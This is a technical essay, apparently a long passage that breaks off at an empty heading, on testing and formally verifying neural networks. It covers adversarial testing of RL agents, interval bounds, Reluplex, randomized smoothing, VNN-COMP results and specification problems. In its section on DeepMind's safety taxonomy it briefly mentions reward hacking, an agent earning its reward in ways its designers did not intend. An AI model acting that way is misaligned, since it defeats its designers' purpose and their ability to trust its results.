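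| Time to find a failure with the predictor | 1.1 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Time to train the predictor | 5 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate at random | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

In the median case, the search needed 198 times fewer episodes than random testing on Driving and 3,100 times fewer on Humanoid. Including the time needed to train the predictor, it was 27 and 61 times faster, respectively. Rerunning the situations in which the agent had failed during training requires no predictor, but it took about 10,000 episodes in the median case on Humanoid. It found no failures for one agent, because that agent had learned to handle those particular poses but still failed from others.

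The savings were much smaller for estimating the failure rate, at 14-fold and 34-fold, because an estimate must account for every kind of failure, while a search can stop at the first. If a 34-fold saving carried over to the carmaker, it would need about 3 million miles of test driving instead of 100 million. The experiments can't show whether it would carry over, although the saving was larger on the task where failures were rarer.

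Uesato and colleagues also compared 50 versions of a Humanoid agent saved at different points in its training. Random testing produced no failures in 36 of them, even after 500,000 episodes, so it could not rank those 36. With the predictor, the tester chose a version more than three times as reliable. The latest version was not necessarily the safest, because reliability rose and fell during training.

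The method depends on earlier versions of an agent failing in ways related to the final one. If training removes the old weaknesses and introduces a new one, the predictor will steer testing away from it, and the estimated failure rate will probably be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside as a safeguard, which at most doubles the amount of testing. They also acknowledge that adversarial testing provides no guarantees. In both tasks, the simulator detected failures immediately and the testers knew the exact distribution of starting conditions, but neither is true for a car driving in a city.

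### Failures in simple mazes

Another team project found failures that people would be unlikely to look for. In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues studied agents that had to find a goal in a three-dimensional maze from a first-person view. The agents matched human performance on average over randomly generated mazes.

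The researchers kept the agents fixed and used gradient-free optimisation to search for mazes in which an agent earned as little reward as possible. The search found mazes with a high probability of failure, which random sampling almost never produced. Kohli and colleagues report that the probability stayed high after many of the walls were removed. In some of these simpler mazes, the agents never found the goal.

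These results suggest that what makes a maze hard for people is a poor guide to what makes it hard for an agent. A person designing a hard test would probably add walls, and so might miss the worst cases. Ruderman and colleagues also found that mazes where one agent failed caused others to fail, even agents with significantly different architectures. This makes it less likely that the failures were peculiar to one network, and suggests that something the agents shared, such as the range of mazes they trained on, was at least partly responsible.

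### Its place inside DeepMind

DeepMind also had a technical AGI safety team, which worked on the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could in principle solve any problem. In his interview with Wiblin and Harris, Kohli called this team and his own "sister teams" that worked closely together and shared techniques. His team dealt with problems machine learning systems already had, while the AGI team dealt with problems that would arise as systems became much more powerful.

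In September 2018, DeepMind's safety researchers started a blog. Victoria Krakovna, posting as Vika (2018), in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*, announced its first article, in which Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and the DeepMind safety team divided technical AI safety into three areas:

- specification, or defining the purpose of the system;
- robustness, or designing the system to withstand perturbations;
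- assurance, or monitoring, understanding and controlling what the system does, before and during its use.

The division was broad enough to cover both teams' work. Krakovna and others used it to organise a workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2019, where Ruderman and colleagues presented their mazes. Krakovna (2019) writes in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* that one of the main goals was to bring together researchers on near-term and long-term safety. She lists verification under robustness, next to worst-case robustness. Specification covers problems such as side effects and reward hacking, in which an agent earns its reward in a way its designers did not want.

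CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, and others adopted the same three areas. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) still describes specification as "defining the system's purpose".

By this division, Kohli's team worked mostly on robustness. Its methods check whether a system satisfies a given specification. The AGI team worked more on the separate question of whether the specification describes what people want.

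### What the team hoped to do next

The 2019 statement ends with four directions for future work:

1. Use AI to help test and verify AI. Kohli and colleagues expected it to become harder to design good tests by hand as systems grew more complex. The failure predictor was an early step in this direction.
2. Build publicly available tools that show engineers how a system might fail before it causes widespread harm. This would require some standardisation of testing and verification methods.
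3. Extend work on adversarial examples beyond small changes to images, to properties that matter directly in the real world. Qin and others on the team had already begun to look at other specifications.
4. Learn specifications. People often find it difficult to state precisely what correct behaviour is, so systems would have to start from a partial specification and learn the rest from people's feedback on what they do.

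Only the fourth deals with where specifications come from. Kohli and colleagues considered it necessary for increasingly intelligent agents that act in unstructured environments, where a list of properties written in advance would omit the most. If a system learns part of its specification from feedback, a verifier can show that the system satisfies the learned specification, but not that this specification is correct.

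## How can a property of a neural network be proved?

Early attempts to prove properties of neural networks mostly concerned local robustness, meaning that no small change to a given input alters the answer. Local robustness may not be the right property to want from a network, but it is easy to write down, and the methods for proving it also work for many other relationships between inputs and outputs.

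### Robustness as an optimisation problem

A classifier computes a score for every label and picks the label with the highest score. Take an image x₀ with correct label y, and some wrong label j. The margin is the score of y minus the score of j. The network is robust at x₀ if, for every wrong label j,

min [ z_y(x) − z_j(x) ] > 0, with the minimum over all x within ε of x₀.

Here z_y(x) is the score of label y on input x. "Within ε" usually means that no pixel changes by more than ε, though all may change at once.

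An attack may overestimate this minimum, so a proof needs a lower bound on it. If that bound is positive, no change within ε can alter the answer. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that missed such a change. The gradient attack took 200 steps from each of 10 random starting points and could not change how a network classified a handwritten eight. An exhaustive search then found an image within the same distance that the network classified as a two.

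The following network is small enough to check by hand. Its inputs are x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, and it has two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
margin = h₁ − h₂ + 0.1

The ReLU (rectified linear unit) function replaces negative values with zero. At the given input, h₁ is 0.2, h₂ is 0 and the margin is 0.3.

### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest way to get a lower limit on the margin is interval bound propagation, which computes lower and upper limits for every unit, layer by layer. Gowal and colleagues describe each range by its centre μ and its radius r. A layer that multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix W and adds constants b turns these into

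μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r,

where |W| is W with all its minus signs removed. The radii always add up, because the method assumes that every input moves in the most harmful direction. To pass a range through a ReLU, it applies the ReLU to both ends. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

Let ε be 0.05 in the example. Then x₁ − x₂ has centre 0.2 and radius 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1, so h₁ lies between 0.1 and 0.3. The sum x₁ + x₂ − 1 lies between −0.1 and 0.1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.1. The margin is therefore at least 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.1, which proves that the network is robust.

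With ε = 0.1, h₁ lies between 0 and 0.4, and h₂ between 0 and 0.2. The lower limit on the margin is now 0 − 0.2 + 0.1 = −0.1, which is too low to prove robustness. It isn't a counterexample either, because no input produces this margin. For h₁ to be 0, x₁ would have to be 0.5, while for h₂ to be 0.2, x₁ would have to be 0.7. Interval bounds don't account for both units receiving the same x₁. The true minimum is 0.1, so the network is robust, but the method fails to show it.

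### Splitting into cases

The verifier can prove the property at ε = 0.1 by handling the two states of h₂ separately. Within this range x₁ is never below x₂, so h₁ is x₁ − x₂.

- **If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1,** then h₂ = 0 and the margin is x₁ − x₂ + 0.1. Since x₁ is at least 0.5 and x₂ at most 0.5, the margin is at least 0.1.
- **If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1,** then h₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1. The margin is (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.1, which simplifies to 1.1 − 2x₂. Since x₂ is at most 0.5, this is also at least 0.1.

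The proof also depends on x₁ cancelling out in the second case, because separate intervals for h₁ and h₂ still give −0.1 after the split. It can cancel because a ReLU network becomes a linear formula once the verifier has fixed which units are on and which are off. Standard methods can then find the exact minimum of that formula.

The same approach, with a further split on the sign of x₁ − x₂, proves robustness for every ε below 0.15. This is the true limit, because at ε = 0.15 the input (0.55, 0.55) has a margin of zero. Interval bounds prove robustness only up to ε = 0.075.

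Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues built a verifier on this principle and described it in *Reluplex* (2017). The user specifies a range of inputs and an unwanted output, and Reluplex looks for an input in the range that produces it. The solver extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for systems of linear equations and inequalities. Each hidden unit gets one variable for its value before the ReLU and one for its value after. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which adapts the method to image networks, explains that the solver lets these two variables temporarily violate the ReLU relation and repairs the violations as it goes. It splits a unit into its "on" and "off" cases only when necessary, and often it isn't. If every case is impossible, no input in the range can produce the unwanted output.

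Proving a property of a neural network is hard because there can be so many cases to check. If n units could each be on or off, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, which puts it in a large family of problems for which no known method is fast in every case, and researchers don't expect to find one.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a set of test networks that illustrate why verification is hard. Each network encodes a logical formula made of clauses such as "A or B or C". A single unit can represent this clause as 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c), where a, b and c are 1 for true and 0 for false. The result is 1 if at least one is true and 0 if none is. Other units rule out inputs between 0 and 1. A formula with v variables and m clauses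 needs only m + 2v hidden units, and the network's main output reaches 1 only if some assignment makes every clause true. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also quickly determine whether any formula of this kind can be satisfied, which is a classic hard problem in computer science.

Real networks are often easier than this worst case. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The prototype has 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units, five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft and five possible advisories. One property is that the network must advise a strong right turn if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. Such a property covers a whole range of flight situations, unlike local robustness, which covers only inputs near a given one.

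In principle, 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original runs took between seconds and days, and some did not finish. The networks were still about ten times larger than any earlier methods could handle.

### A tighter bound from multipliers

A relaxation is a compromise between interval bounds and case splits. It replaces the exact problem with an easier one whose minimum is never higher than the original's. *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018), from DeepMind, uses duality to construct such a relaxation.

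The worked example shows the idea. Let a and b stand for the values that enter the two ReLUs. They ought to equal x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − 1, but the relaxation lets them take any value within their interval limits. It then adds each discrepancy, times a multiplier, to the margin:

g(λ₁, λ₂) = min [ ReLU(a) − ReLU(b) + 0.1 + λ₁(x₁ − x₂ − a) + λ₂(x₁ + x₂ − 1 − b) ].

If there are no discrepancies, the added terms vanish and the expression equals the ordinary margin. Every real input is therefore still among the candidates, so g cannot exceed the true minimum, whatever the multipliers. If both multipliers are zero, g is the interval bound, which is −0.1 at ε = 0.1. With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = −½, g rises to 0.

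No choice of multipliers gives a lower limit above 0 here, so the relaxation narrowly fails to prove robustness at ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.09 it succeeds, with a lower limit of 0.03. Intervals give −0.06 for the same ε, and the true minimum is 0.12.

Every choice of multipliers gives a valid bound, so the search for better multipliers can stop at any time. Dvijotham and colleagues emphasise this advantage over exact methods, which may run for days and return nothing. Their method also handles many kinds of unit besides ReLU. However, it can fail to prove true properties, as in the example, and running it longer doesn't always help.

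### Training a network to be easier to verify

*Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) concluded that verification did not yet scale to modern networks. It proposed using algorithms designed for neural networks and designing networks to be easier to verify. Gowal and colleagues took the second approach by including the interval bounds in training.

For each training image, they compute a set of worst-case scores ẑ, which combines the lower limit for the correct label with the upper limits for all the others. Training then reduces

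L = κ · ℓ(z, y) + (1 − κ) · ℓ(ẑ, y),

where z is the network's ordinary scores and ℓ measures how wrong a set of scores is. The first term rewards accuracy on the original image, and the second rewards a network for which interval bounds give a proof. At the start, κ is 1 and ε is 0, so training is entirely ordinary. Gowal and colleagues then slowly lower κ to ½ and raise ε to its target. They found that training was unstable without a gradual schedule of this kind.

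They also avoid computing separate bounds for the final scores. Suppose that one hidden unit h lies between 1 and 2, the correct label scores 3h, and a wrong label scores 2h. Separate bounds allow a correct score as low as 3 and a wrong score as high as 4, so an error seems possible. But the margin is 3h − 2h = h, which is at least 1. Merging the final layer with the property in this way tightens the bounds without extra computation.

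Gowal and colleagues got good results with interval bounds, although other researchers had assumed that good results required tighter relaxations and more computation. Interval bounds are very loose on an ordinary network, but training with them changes the weights until the bounds become tight. The method also needs so little computation that Gowal and colleagues could train larger networks and try many more settings.

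The table shows their results on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. Verified error is the share of test images for which the verifier cannot prove that the network answers correctly under every allowed change.

| Images | Ordinary error | Verified error | Previous best verified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | about 1.7% | 8.05% | 19.32% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | about 50.5% | 67.96% | 78.22% |

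They measured verified error with an exact solver instead of interval bounds, allowing it up to 10 minutes per image. If the solver ran out of time, they tried a relaxation, and if that also failed, they counted the image as an error. The true figures may therefore be slightly lower.

On MNIST the method worked well. On CIFAR-10, the network misclassified about half of the ordinary images, and the verifier could prove a correct answer for fewer than a third. The team also trained a network on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, with ε = 1/255. Gowal and colleagues described it as the first provably robust model on ImageNet, but its verified error was 93.87 per cent, meaning that the verifier could prove a correct answer for only about 6 per cent of the images. Random guessing would give an error of 99.9 per cent.

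### Randomized smoothing

The methods so far all use the network's weights. Randomized smoothing needs only its answers, so it works on networks of any size. Start with any classifier f. To classify an image x, add random noise to every pixel many times over, and run f on each noisy copy. The smoothed classifier g returns the most common answer:

g(x) = the label c for which P( f(x + η) = c ) is highest.

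The noise η follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

Suppose that f gives the label "cat" to noisy copies of x with probability p, which is more than one half. If someone changes x slightly, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by the same amount. The new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one, so the probability of "cat" can't fall far. It falls fastest if the boundary between "cat" and everything else is flat and lies directly across the direction of movement. In that case it reaches one half at a distance of

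R = σ · q(p),

where q(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. Within that distance, g must still answer "cat". With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.84, for example, R is about 0.5. Earlier work had derived smaller radii. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved this one and showed that it is tight.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so testers have to estimate it from samples, which makes the guarantee statistical. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the label "cat", a tester who accepts a one in 1,000 chance of a false certificate can claim that p is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of about 2.5σ. More samples make the claim stronger, but the chance of error never reaches zero. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) calls these guarantees probabilistic. They also apply only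 to g, which must run the network many times to give one answer, and not to the original f.

Cohen and colleagues built an ImageNet classifier that gave a certified correct answer on 49 per cent of images at a radius of 0.5. This figure is not directly comparable with the 6 per cent from interval bounds, because smoothing uses Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A radius of 0.5 allows one colour value to change by 127 levels out of 255 if no others change. If the change is spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values of a typical ImageNet input, each can move by only a third of a level. Covering every image whose values each change by up to 8 levels would require a radius of about 12.

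*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes attempts to certify regions of other shapes with other kinds of noise, and several negative results about what smoothing can achieve.

### What verifiers can handle now

Since 2020, researchers have compared their tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. The organisers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost. Each test instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. Seven tools took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and 13 took part in July 2026.

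α,β-CROWN, a verifier led by researchers at the University of Illinois, won in both years. It combines several of the ideas above. For each unit it computes two linear functions of the inputs as limits, where interval propagation computes two numbers. In the worked example at ε = 0.1, h₂ is never above (x₁ + x₂ − 0.8)/2. Subtracting this from h₁ and adding 0.1 gives a margin of at least 0.5x₁ − 1.5x₂ + 0.5, which is never below 0. That matches the best result from multipliers, because x₁ has partly cancelled out. If the bound is not good enough, α,β-CROWN splits a unit into its two cases and computes new bounds for each, thousands at a time on a graphics processor.

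In the main track of 2026, it solved 3,164 of 3,373 instances (94 per cent), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. This overall share is a poor guide to its performance on image networks, because almost a third of the instances come from one set of small sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each. The table shows some of the other sets.

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Instances | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
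|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advisories over ranges of flight situations | 186 | 100% |
| Quadrotor drone controller | 275 | Stability | 80 | 100% |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | Validity in every state within set limits | 12 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Local robustness | 200 | 80% |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | Local robustness | 200 | 88.5% |
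| VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier | 138 million | Robustness to changes in one to all pixels | 18 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Local robustness, ε = 1/255 | 200 | 61.5% |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Local robustness | 45 | 80% |

Verifying small control networks is now routine. Three tools solved every ACAS Xu instance within the 116-second limit, and α,β-CROWN often needed only about two seconds. These networks have few inputs, so a verifier can also divide the input range into ever smaller pieces, which is hopeless for an image with thousands of pixels. A solved instance doesn't necessarily mean a safe network, however, and six of the 12 safety certificates turned out to be invalid.

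How hard a network is to verify depends less on its number of parameters than on how many units the bounds leave undecided and how complicated its operations are. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the small transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, some of which allow only a single pixel to change. Transformers multiply computed values by one another, which is much harder to bound than a ReLU. The transformers in the competition have only two or three layers, and their designers simplified them to make verification feasible. Even VGG-16 is tiny compared with current language models, and certifying those is a different problem.

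Some of these shares understate what verifiers can do, because the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer sets exclude images that a basic method could already verify. The traffic-sign result is worse than it looks, because all 36 solved instances were counterexamples and no tool proved any of those properties.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, far more than any other. These results may not be reliable, because the organisers do not check proofs. They treat a claimed proof as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. The transformer set leaves out most images with known adversarial examples, so a false claim of proof there would probably go undetected. The organisers also marked ten of ACT's answers on other sets as incorrect.

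The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 instances with no answers marked incorrect. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. In 2019 Kohli and colleagues hoped that AI would help to verify AI, and Vibecheck is one example of it doing so.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

The competition also included six image classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University had trained with a recent method based on Gowal and colleagues'. He describes the classifiers as state of the art. Before the competition, he ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table shows four of the six classifiers.

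| Images | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 | Standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Networks trained only for accuracy classify more than 95 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Certified training lowers that accuracy by at least 10 percentage points at ε = 2/255 and by nearly 40 at ε = 8/255. Few designers of driverless cars would accept a detector that misses so much more in ordinary conditions in exchange for a proof about tiny changes to the pixels.

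Progress on the harder setting has been slow. In 2018, Gowal and colleagues reported a verified error of 67.96 per cent on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, or a certified accuracy of 32 per cent. Eight years later, certified accuracy is 35.5 per cent. Ordinary accuracy improved more, from about 49.5 to 57.2 per cent. A faster verifier would hardly help, since certified accuracy would be only 36.8 per cent even if every undecided image were robust. The limit lies in the networks and how researchers train them. These results are what one would expect if a network cannot be both accurate and robust, a possibility that Goodfellow and Papernot raised in 2017, but they don't prove it.

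At ε = 2/255 the verifier matters more. The wide network has better ordinary accuracy than the standard one but lower certified accuracy, and the verifier could not determine whether it is robust on 14.3 per cent of the images. If it were robust on all of them, its certified accuracy would be 74.6 per cent. Kaulen argues that better training has limited practical value if nobody can establish the resulting guarantees in a reasonable time. α,β-CROWN solved 63 per cent of the 60 instances he chose for the competition, many of which had timed out before.

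### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Most of these proofs treat the network as a function of real numbers, but computers round. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 is 100,000,000, because the format has no room for the last digit. If a network adds 100,000,000 to an input of 1 and then subtracts 100,000,000, a proof over real numbers would correctly conclude that the output is 1, but the computer would return 0. Training is unlikely to produce such weights, but a dishonest supplier could insert them deliberately. In ordinary networks the errors are much smaller and matter only if the margin is close to zero. They can also differ from one computer to another, since the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions.

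The verifier Reluplex also rounded its calculations, using floating-point arithmetic because exact fractions would have been too slow. A tiny rounding error in a bound could make a false property look true.

The competition had to deal with this when two tools disagreed. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that violated the property only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both would count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample must satisfy the exact limits on the input. If its output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result no longer counts against a tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a compromise, and that the status of some borderline cases will always depend on the software and hardware that run the network.

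A verifier can round every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that rounding errors cannot make a false property appear proved. PyRAT, a French tool that came third in 2026, does this when it runs on an ordinary processor. Engineers can also require a margin comfortably above zero, though fewer properties can then be proved.

Ordinary programming mistakes are probably a bigger danger. The test networks that encode logical formulas are meant to catch them, since their designer knows the right answers in advance. Another set contains counterexamples hidden where standard attacks are unlikely to find them. α,β-CROWN's only answer marked incorrect in the main track came from that set. Across the track, the organisers marked 94 answers from NeuralSAT and 58 from nnenum as incorrect, including cases where the tool found a violation but failed to supply a valid counterexample. The organisers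 eventually want to require every verifier to write out its proof so that a much simpler program can check it.

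## What should a learned system be verified against?

A verifier can only prove a property that someone has specified. Seshia and colleagues asked what that property should be for the part of a driverless car that distinguishes humans from other objects. A program that sorts lists has a simple specification that covers every possible input, which is that the output must contain the same items as the input, in order. There is no similar rule for every image of a street, because it would have to define what a person looks like from any angle, in the dark or half hidden behind a van. Seshia and colleagues thought it might be impossible to write a specification for tasks that involve a version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human.

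### Labelled images and robustness

Developers of neural networks usually rely on labelled images instead. The Berkeley group later described this as treating data as the specification. A formal specification defines correct behaviour for all possible inputs, whereas labels define it only for the images in the collection. A program that memorised the labels and answered "no pedestrian" for every other image would match every label but miss every pedestrian in a new image. Testing on other images would expose this program, but test accuracy doesn't prove that a program will classify any particular new image correctly. The Berkeley group also warned that the data may be limited, biased or supplied by non-experts.

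Local robustness extends each image's label to a small neighbourhood of that image. This adds an enormous number of images, but they all look like ones already in the collection. Without the labels, robustness doesn't require correct answers, since a detector that always answers "no pedestrian" is robust.

Requiring robustness everywhere doesn't help either. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai and colleagues, 2018) surveyed the properties proposed for networks. One form of "global robustness" requires similar outputs for any two inputs closer together than some limit. If "similar" means "the same label", only a useless network can satisfy this. A photograph of a pedestrian can be turned into a photograph of an empty road in steps smaller than that limit. No step may change the label, so both photographs must get the same label.

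The choice of neighbourhood is also somewhat arbitrary, as Goodfellow and Papernot had noted. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues point out in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) that the search for adversarial inputs depends on the adversary's goals and capabilities. Putting a sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels a lot, while tampering with the camera may change all of them a little. Seshia wrote on a lecture slide that there is "No uniform way to define adversary or attacks".

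### Properties that engineers can write down

According to *Neurosymbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, the 2018 survey was the first comprehensive one of its kind. The table lists some of the properties the survey covers besides robustness.

| Property | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input-output relation | If the input meets one condition, the output meets another | A collision-avoidance network advises a right turn when an aircraft approaches from the left |
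| Semantic invariance | Inputs that are equivalent for the task get the same output | A car is still a car after it moves to another part of the image |
| Monotonicity | A better input never gets a worse output | A higher income, with all else equal, never turns an approved loan into a refusal |
| Individual fairness | Similar people get similar outputs | Two applicants with nearly the same finances get the same decision |
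| Demographic parity | The probability of an output doesn't depend on a sensitive attribute | Men and women have the same chance of approval |
| Counterfactual fairness | The output would be the same if a protected attribute were different | The same applicant would get the same decision if she were a man |

All of these specifications are partial. For example, a verifier can prove that a loan approval network is monotonic even if nobody has defined who deserves a loan. A network that refuses every applicant would pass this check.

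Seshia and colleagues also proposed *semantic robustness*, which comes closer to what a pedestrian detector needs. Let s describe a scene by its contents, such as the positions of the people and cars, and let R(s) be the image that a renderer makes from it. A network f is semantically robust if

s ≈ s′ implies f(R(s)) ≈ f(R(s′)).

Changing the pedestrian's coat alters many pixels by large amounts but alters the scene only slightly, so this property covers the change and ε-robustness doesn't. Someone still has to decide which scenes are similar. Moving a pedestrian 30 centimetres, from the kerb into the road, is also a small change, but a car may need to react to it. The property also concerns rendered images, which may differ from what a real camera records. Seshia and colleagues acknowledged that much work remained on describing and rendering scenes.

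### Energy, labels and sums

DeepMind's team looked for properties that reflect what people use a network for. Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) observe in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* that it may be acceptable for a car's vision system to mistake a dog for a cat, but not a tree for another car, a distinction that robustness does not capture.

Qin and colleagues write a specification as F(x, y) ≤ 0, where x is an input and y is the network's output. The inequality must hold for every x in a given set. For robustness, F is a weighted sum of the network's scores. They study three cases in which F is more complicated.

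The first is a network that predicts how a pendulum with friction will move. Friction removes energy, so the predicted next state must never have more energy than the current one. The energy is

E = mgh + ½ml²ω²,

where m is the mass, l the length, h the height, ω the angular speed and g the acceleration due to gravity. Take a pendulum of 1 kilogram and 1 metre, at rest at a height of 0.5 metres, and let g be 10. It has 5 joules. If the network predicts a height of 0.49 metres and a speed of 0.6 radians per second a moment later, the predicted energy is 4.9 + 0.18 = 5.08 joules. An ordinary measure of error would hardly register this, but the pendulum has gained energy from nowhere.

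The second specification assigns a distance to every pair of labels and limits the average distance from the true label, weighted by the probability the network gives each label. Suppose the true label is "dog", with "cat" at a distance of 0.2 and "truck" at a distance of 1. If the network gives "dog" a probability of 70 per cent and "cat" 30 per cent, the average distance is 0.06. If the 30 per cent goes to "truck" instead, the average is 0.3. For CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues took the distances from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and set the limit at 0.23 so that different kinds of vehicle would count as similar, and so would different kinds of animal.

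The third concerns a program that reads handwritten numbers and adds them up, as an accounting system might. Only the total matters. If the program reads 3 as 5 and 8 as 6, both readings are wrong but the total of 11 is right. The experiment required the expected error in the sum of two digits to be at most 1. A real ledger would need different weights, because misreading a digit in the thousands column changes the total a thousand times as much as the same mistake in the units column.

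The verifier handles these formulas by relaxation, as DeepMind's earlier methods did. The label specification shows how. A network turns its scores y into probabilities by computing e^yⱼ for each label j and dividing by the sum over all labels. That sum is always positive, so multiplying through by it turns "the average distance is at most ε" into

Σ e^yⱼ (dⱼ − ε) ≤ 0,

where dⱼ is the distance of label j from the true one. This leaves only the exponentials. If a score lies between 0 and 1, its exponential lies below the straight line from 1 to 2.72. In the middle, the line allows 1.86 where the true value is 1.65. Replacing each curve with the area between it and its line gives a problem whose maximum a solver can find efficiently. If that maximum is below zero, the specification holds.

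Qin and colleagues measured the slack by comparing the share of test inputs for which they had a proof with the share on which an attack found no violation. The true share of inputs that satisfy the specification lies between these two figures. On the label specification, the figures differed by less than 0.9 percentage points for pixel changes of up to 6/255. On the digit sums, the gap was below 1.5 points at 2/255 but about 13 at 6/255, probably because the formula for that specification multiplies probabilities.

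A pendulum's state consists of only three numbers, so the researchers could also check a fine grid of 239,000 points. For changes of up to 0.02, the grid check found no violation for 73.98 per cent of test states, and the relaxation proved 70 per cent safe in about a tenth of the time. The figures for larger changes are hard to reconcile. At 0.06, the gap between the two methods is 22 points. Any violation within 0.02 is also within 0.06, so the grid figure can't be higher than 73.98 per cent, and the relaxation should prove at most 52 per cent. But elsewhere the paper gives 64 per cent for what appears to be the same network.

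They also tested whether such proofs are useful for judging a network. They trained two pendulum networks and penalised one for failing to conserve energy. At 0.06, the verifier proved the specification for 64 per cent of test states with the penalised network and 35 per cent with the other. The two were similarly accurate on single steps. Over 200 steps, the penalised network followed the true motion much more closely and came to rest, while the other kept swinging. Checking the specification therefore revealed a fault that measuring single-step accuracy had not. But the test covered only one pair of networks, and running both for 200 steps would have exposed the fault without any proof.

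Ideally, Qin and colleagues would have proved each specification for all "reasonable" inputs. They found that set difficult to define, even for handwritten digits, so they settled for small neighbourhoods of the test examples. They took F from the laws of physics, but still needed data to determine the inputs for which it should hold.

### Changing the problem

The Berkeley researchers' main answer was to specify the whole car instead of its detector. "When the problem is too hard, perhaps we should change the problem!" wrote Seshia and colleagues. A smaller part of the system is enough if it contains the learned component and engineers can describe it precisely. For an automatic braking system, the 2018 survey writes the requirement as

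G [ AV moving ⇒ dist(x_AV, x_env) > Δ ].

One formal specification requires that whenever an autonomous vehicle (AV) is moving, its distance from any object in the environment exceeds Δ. The formula has no terms for pedestrians or images, so a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a postbox but stops in time still satisfies it.

This works because engineers can describe a car's job without describing perception. But some networks are the whole system, so moving to the system level changes nothing. The survey gives the example of a network that decides on loan applications. The same is true of a program whose only job is to tell people what a photograph shows. Many alignment researchers also doubted that a system-level specification was possible for a highly capable AI, whose job would be to do what people want.

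Even for a car, engineers have to derive the detector's requirements from the formula. Suppose the car needs 40 metres to stop. Missing an obstacle 200 metres away in one frame does no harm if the detector finds it in the next, but the car will hit the obstacle if the detector keeps missing it until it is 30 metres away. A misclassification therefore matters only in certain scenes, and the Berkeley group had methods for finding those scenes.

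The Berkeley group wasn't consistent about what this achieves. In 2018, Seshia and colleagues described the derived constraints as guidance on where to search for counterexamples "rather than a specification for the DNN itself". By 2022, the group was describing such constraints as a specification of the component. The earlier description seems more accurate. "Report every obstacle before it is 40 metres away" is a clear instruction, but a verifier that has only the image can't check it without information about whether the image contains an obstacle. In a simulator, the program that drew the scene has this information. For a photograph, a person has to supply it, so the check again depends on a human label.

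### Scores and rankings

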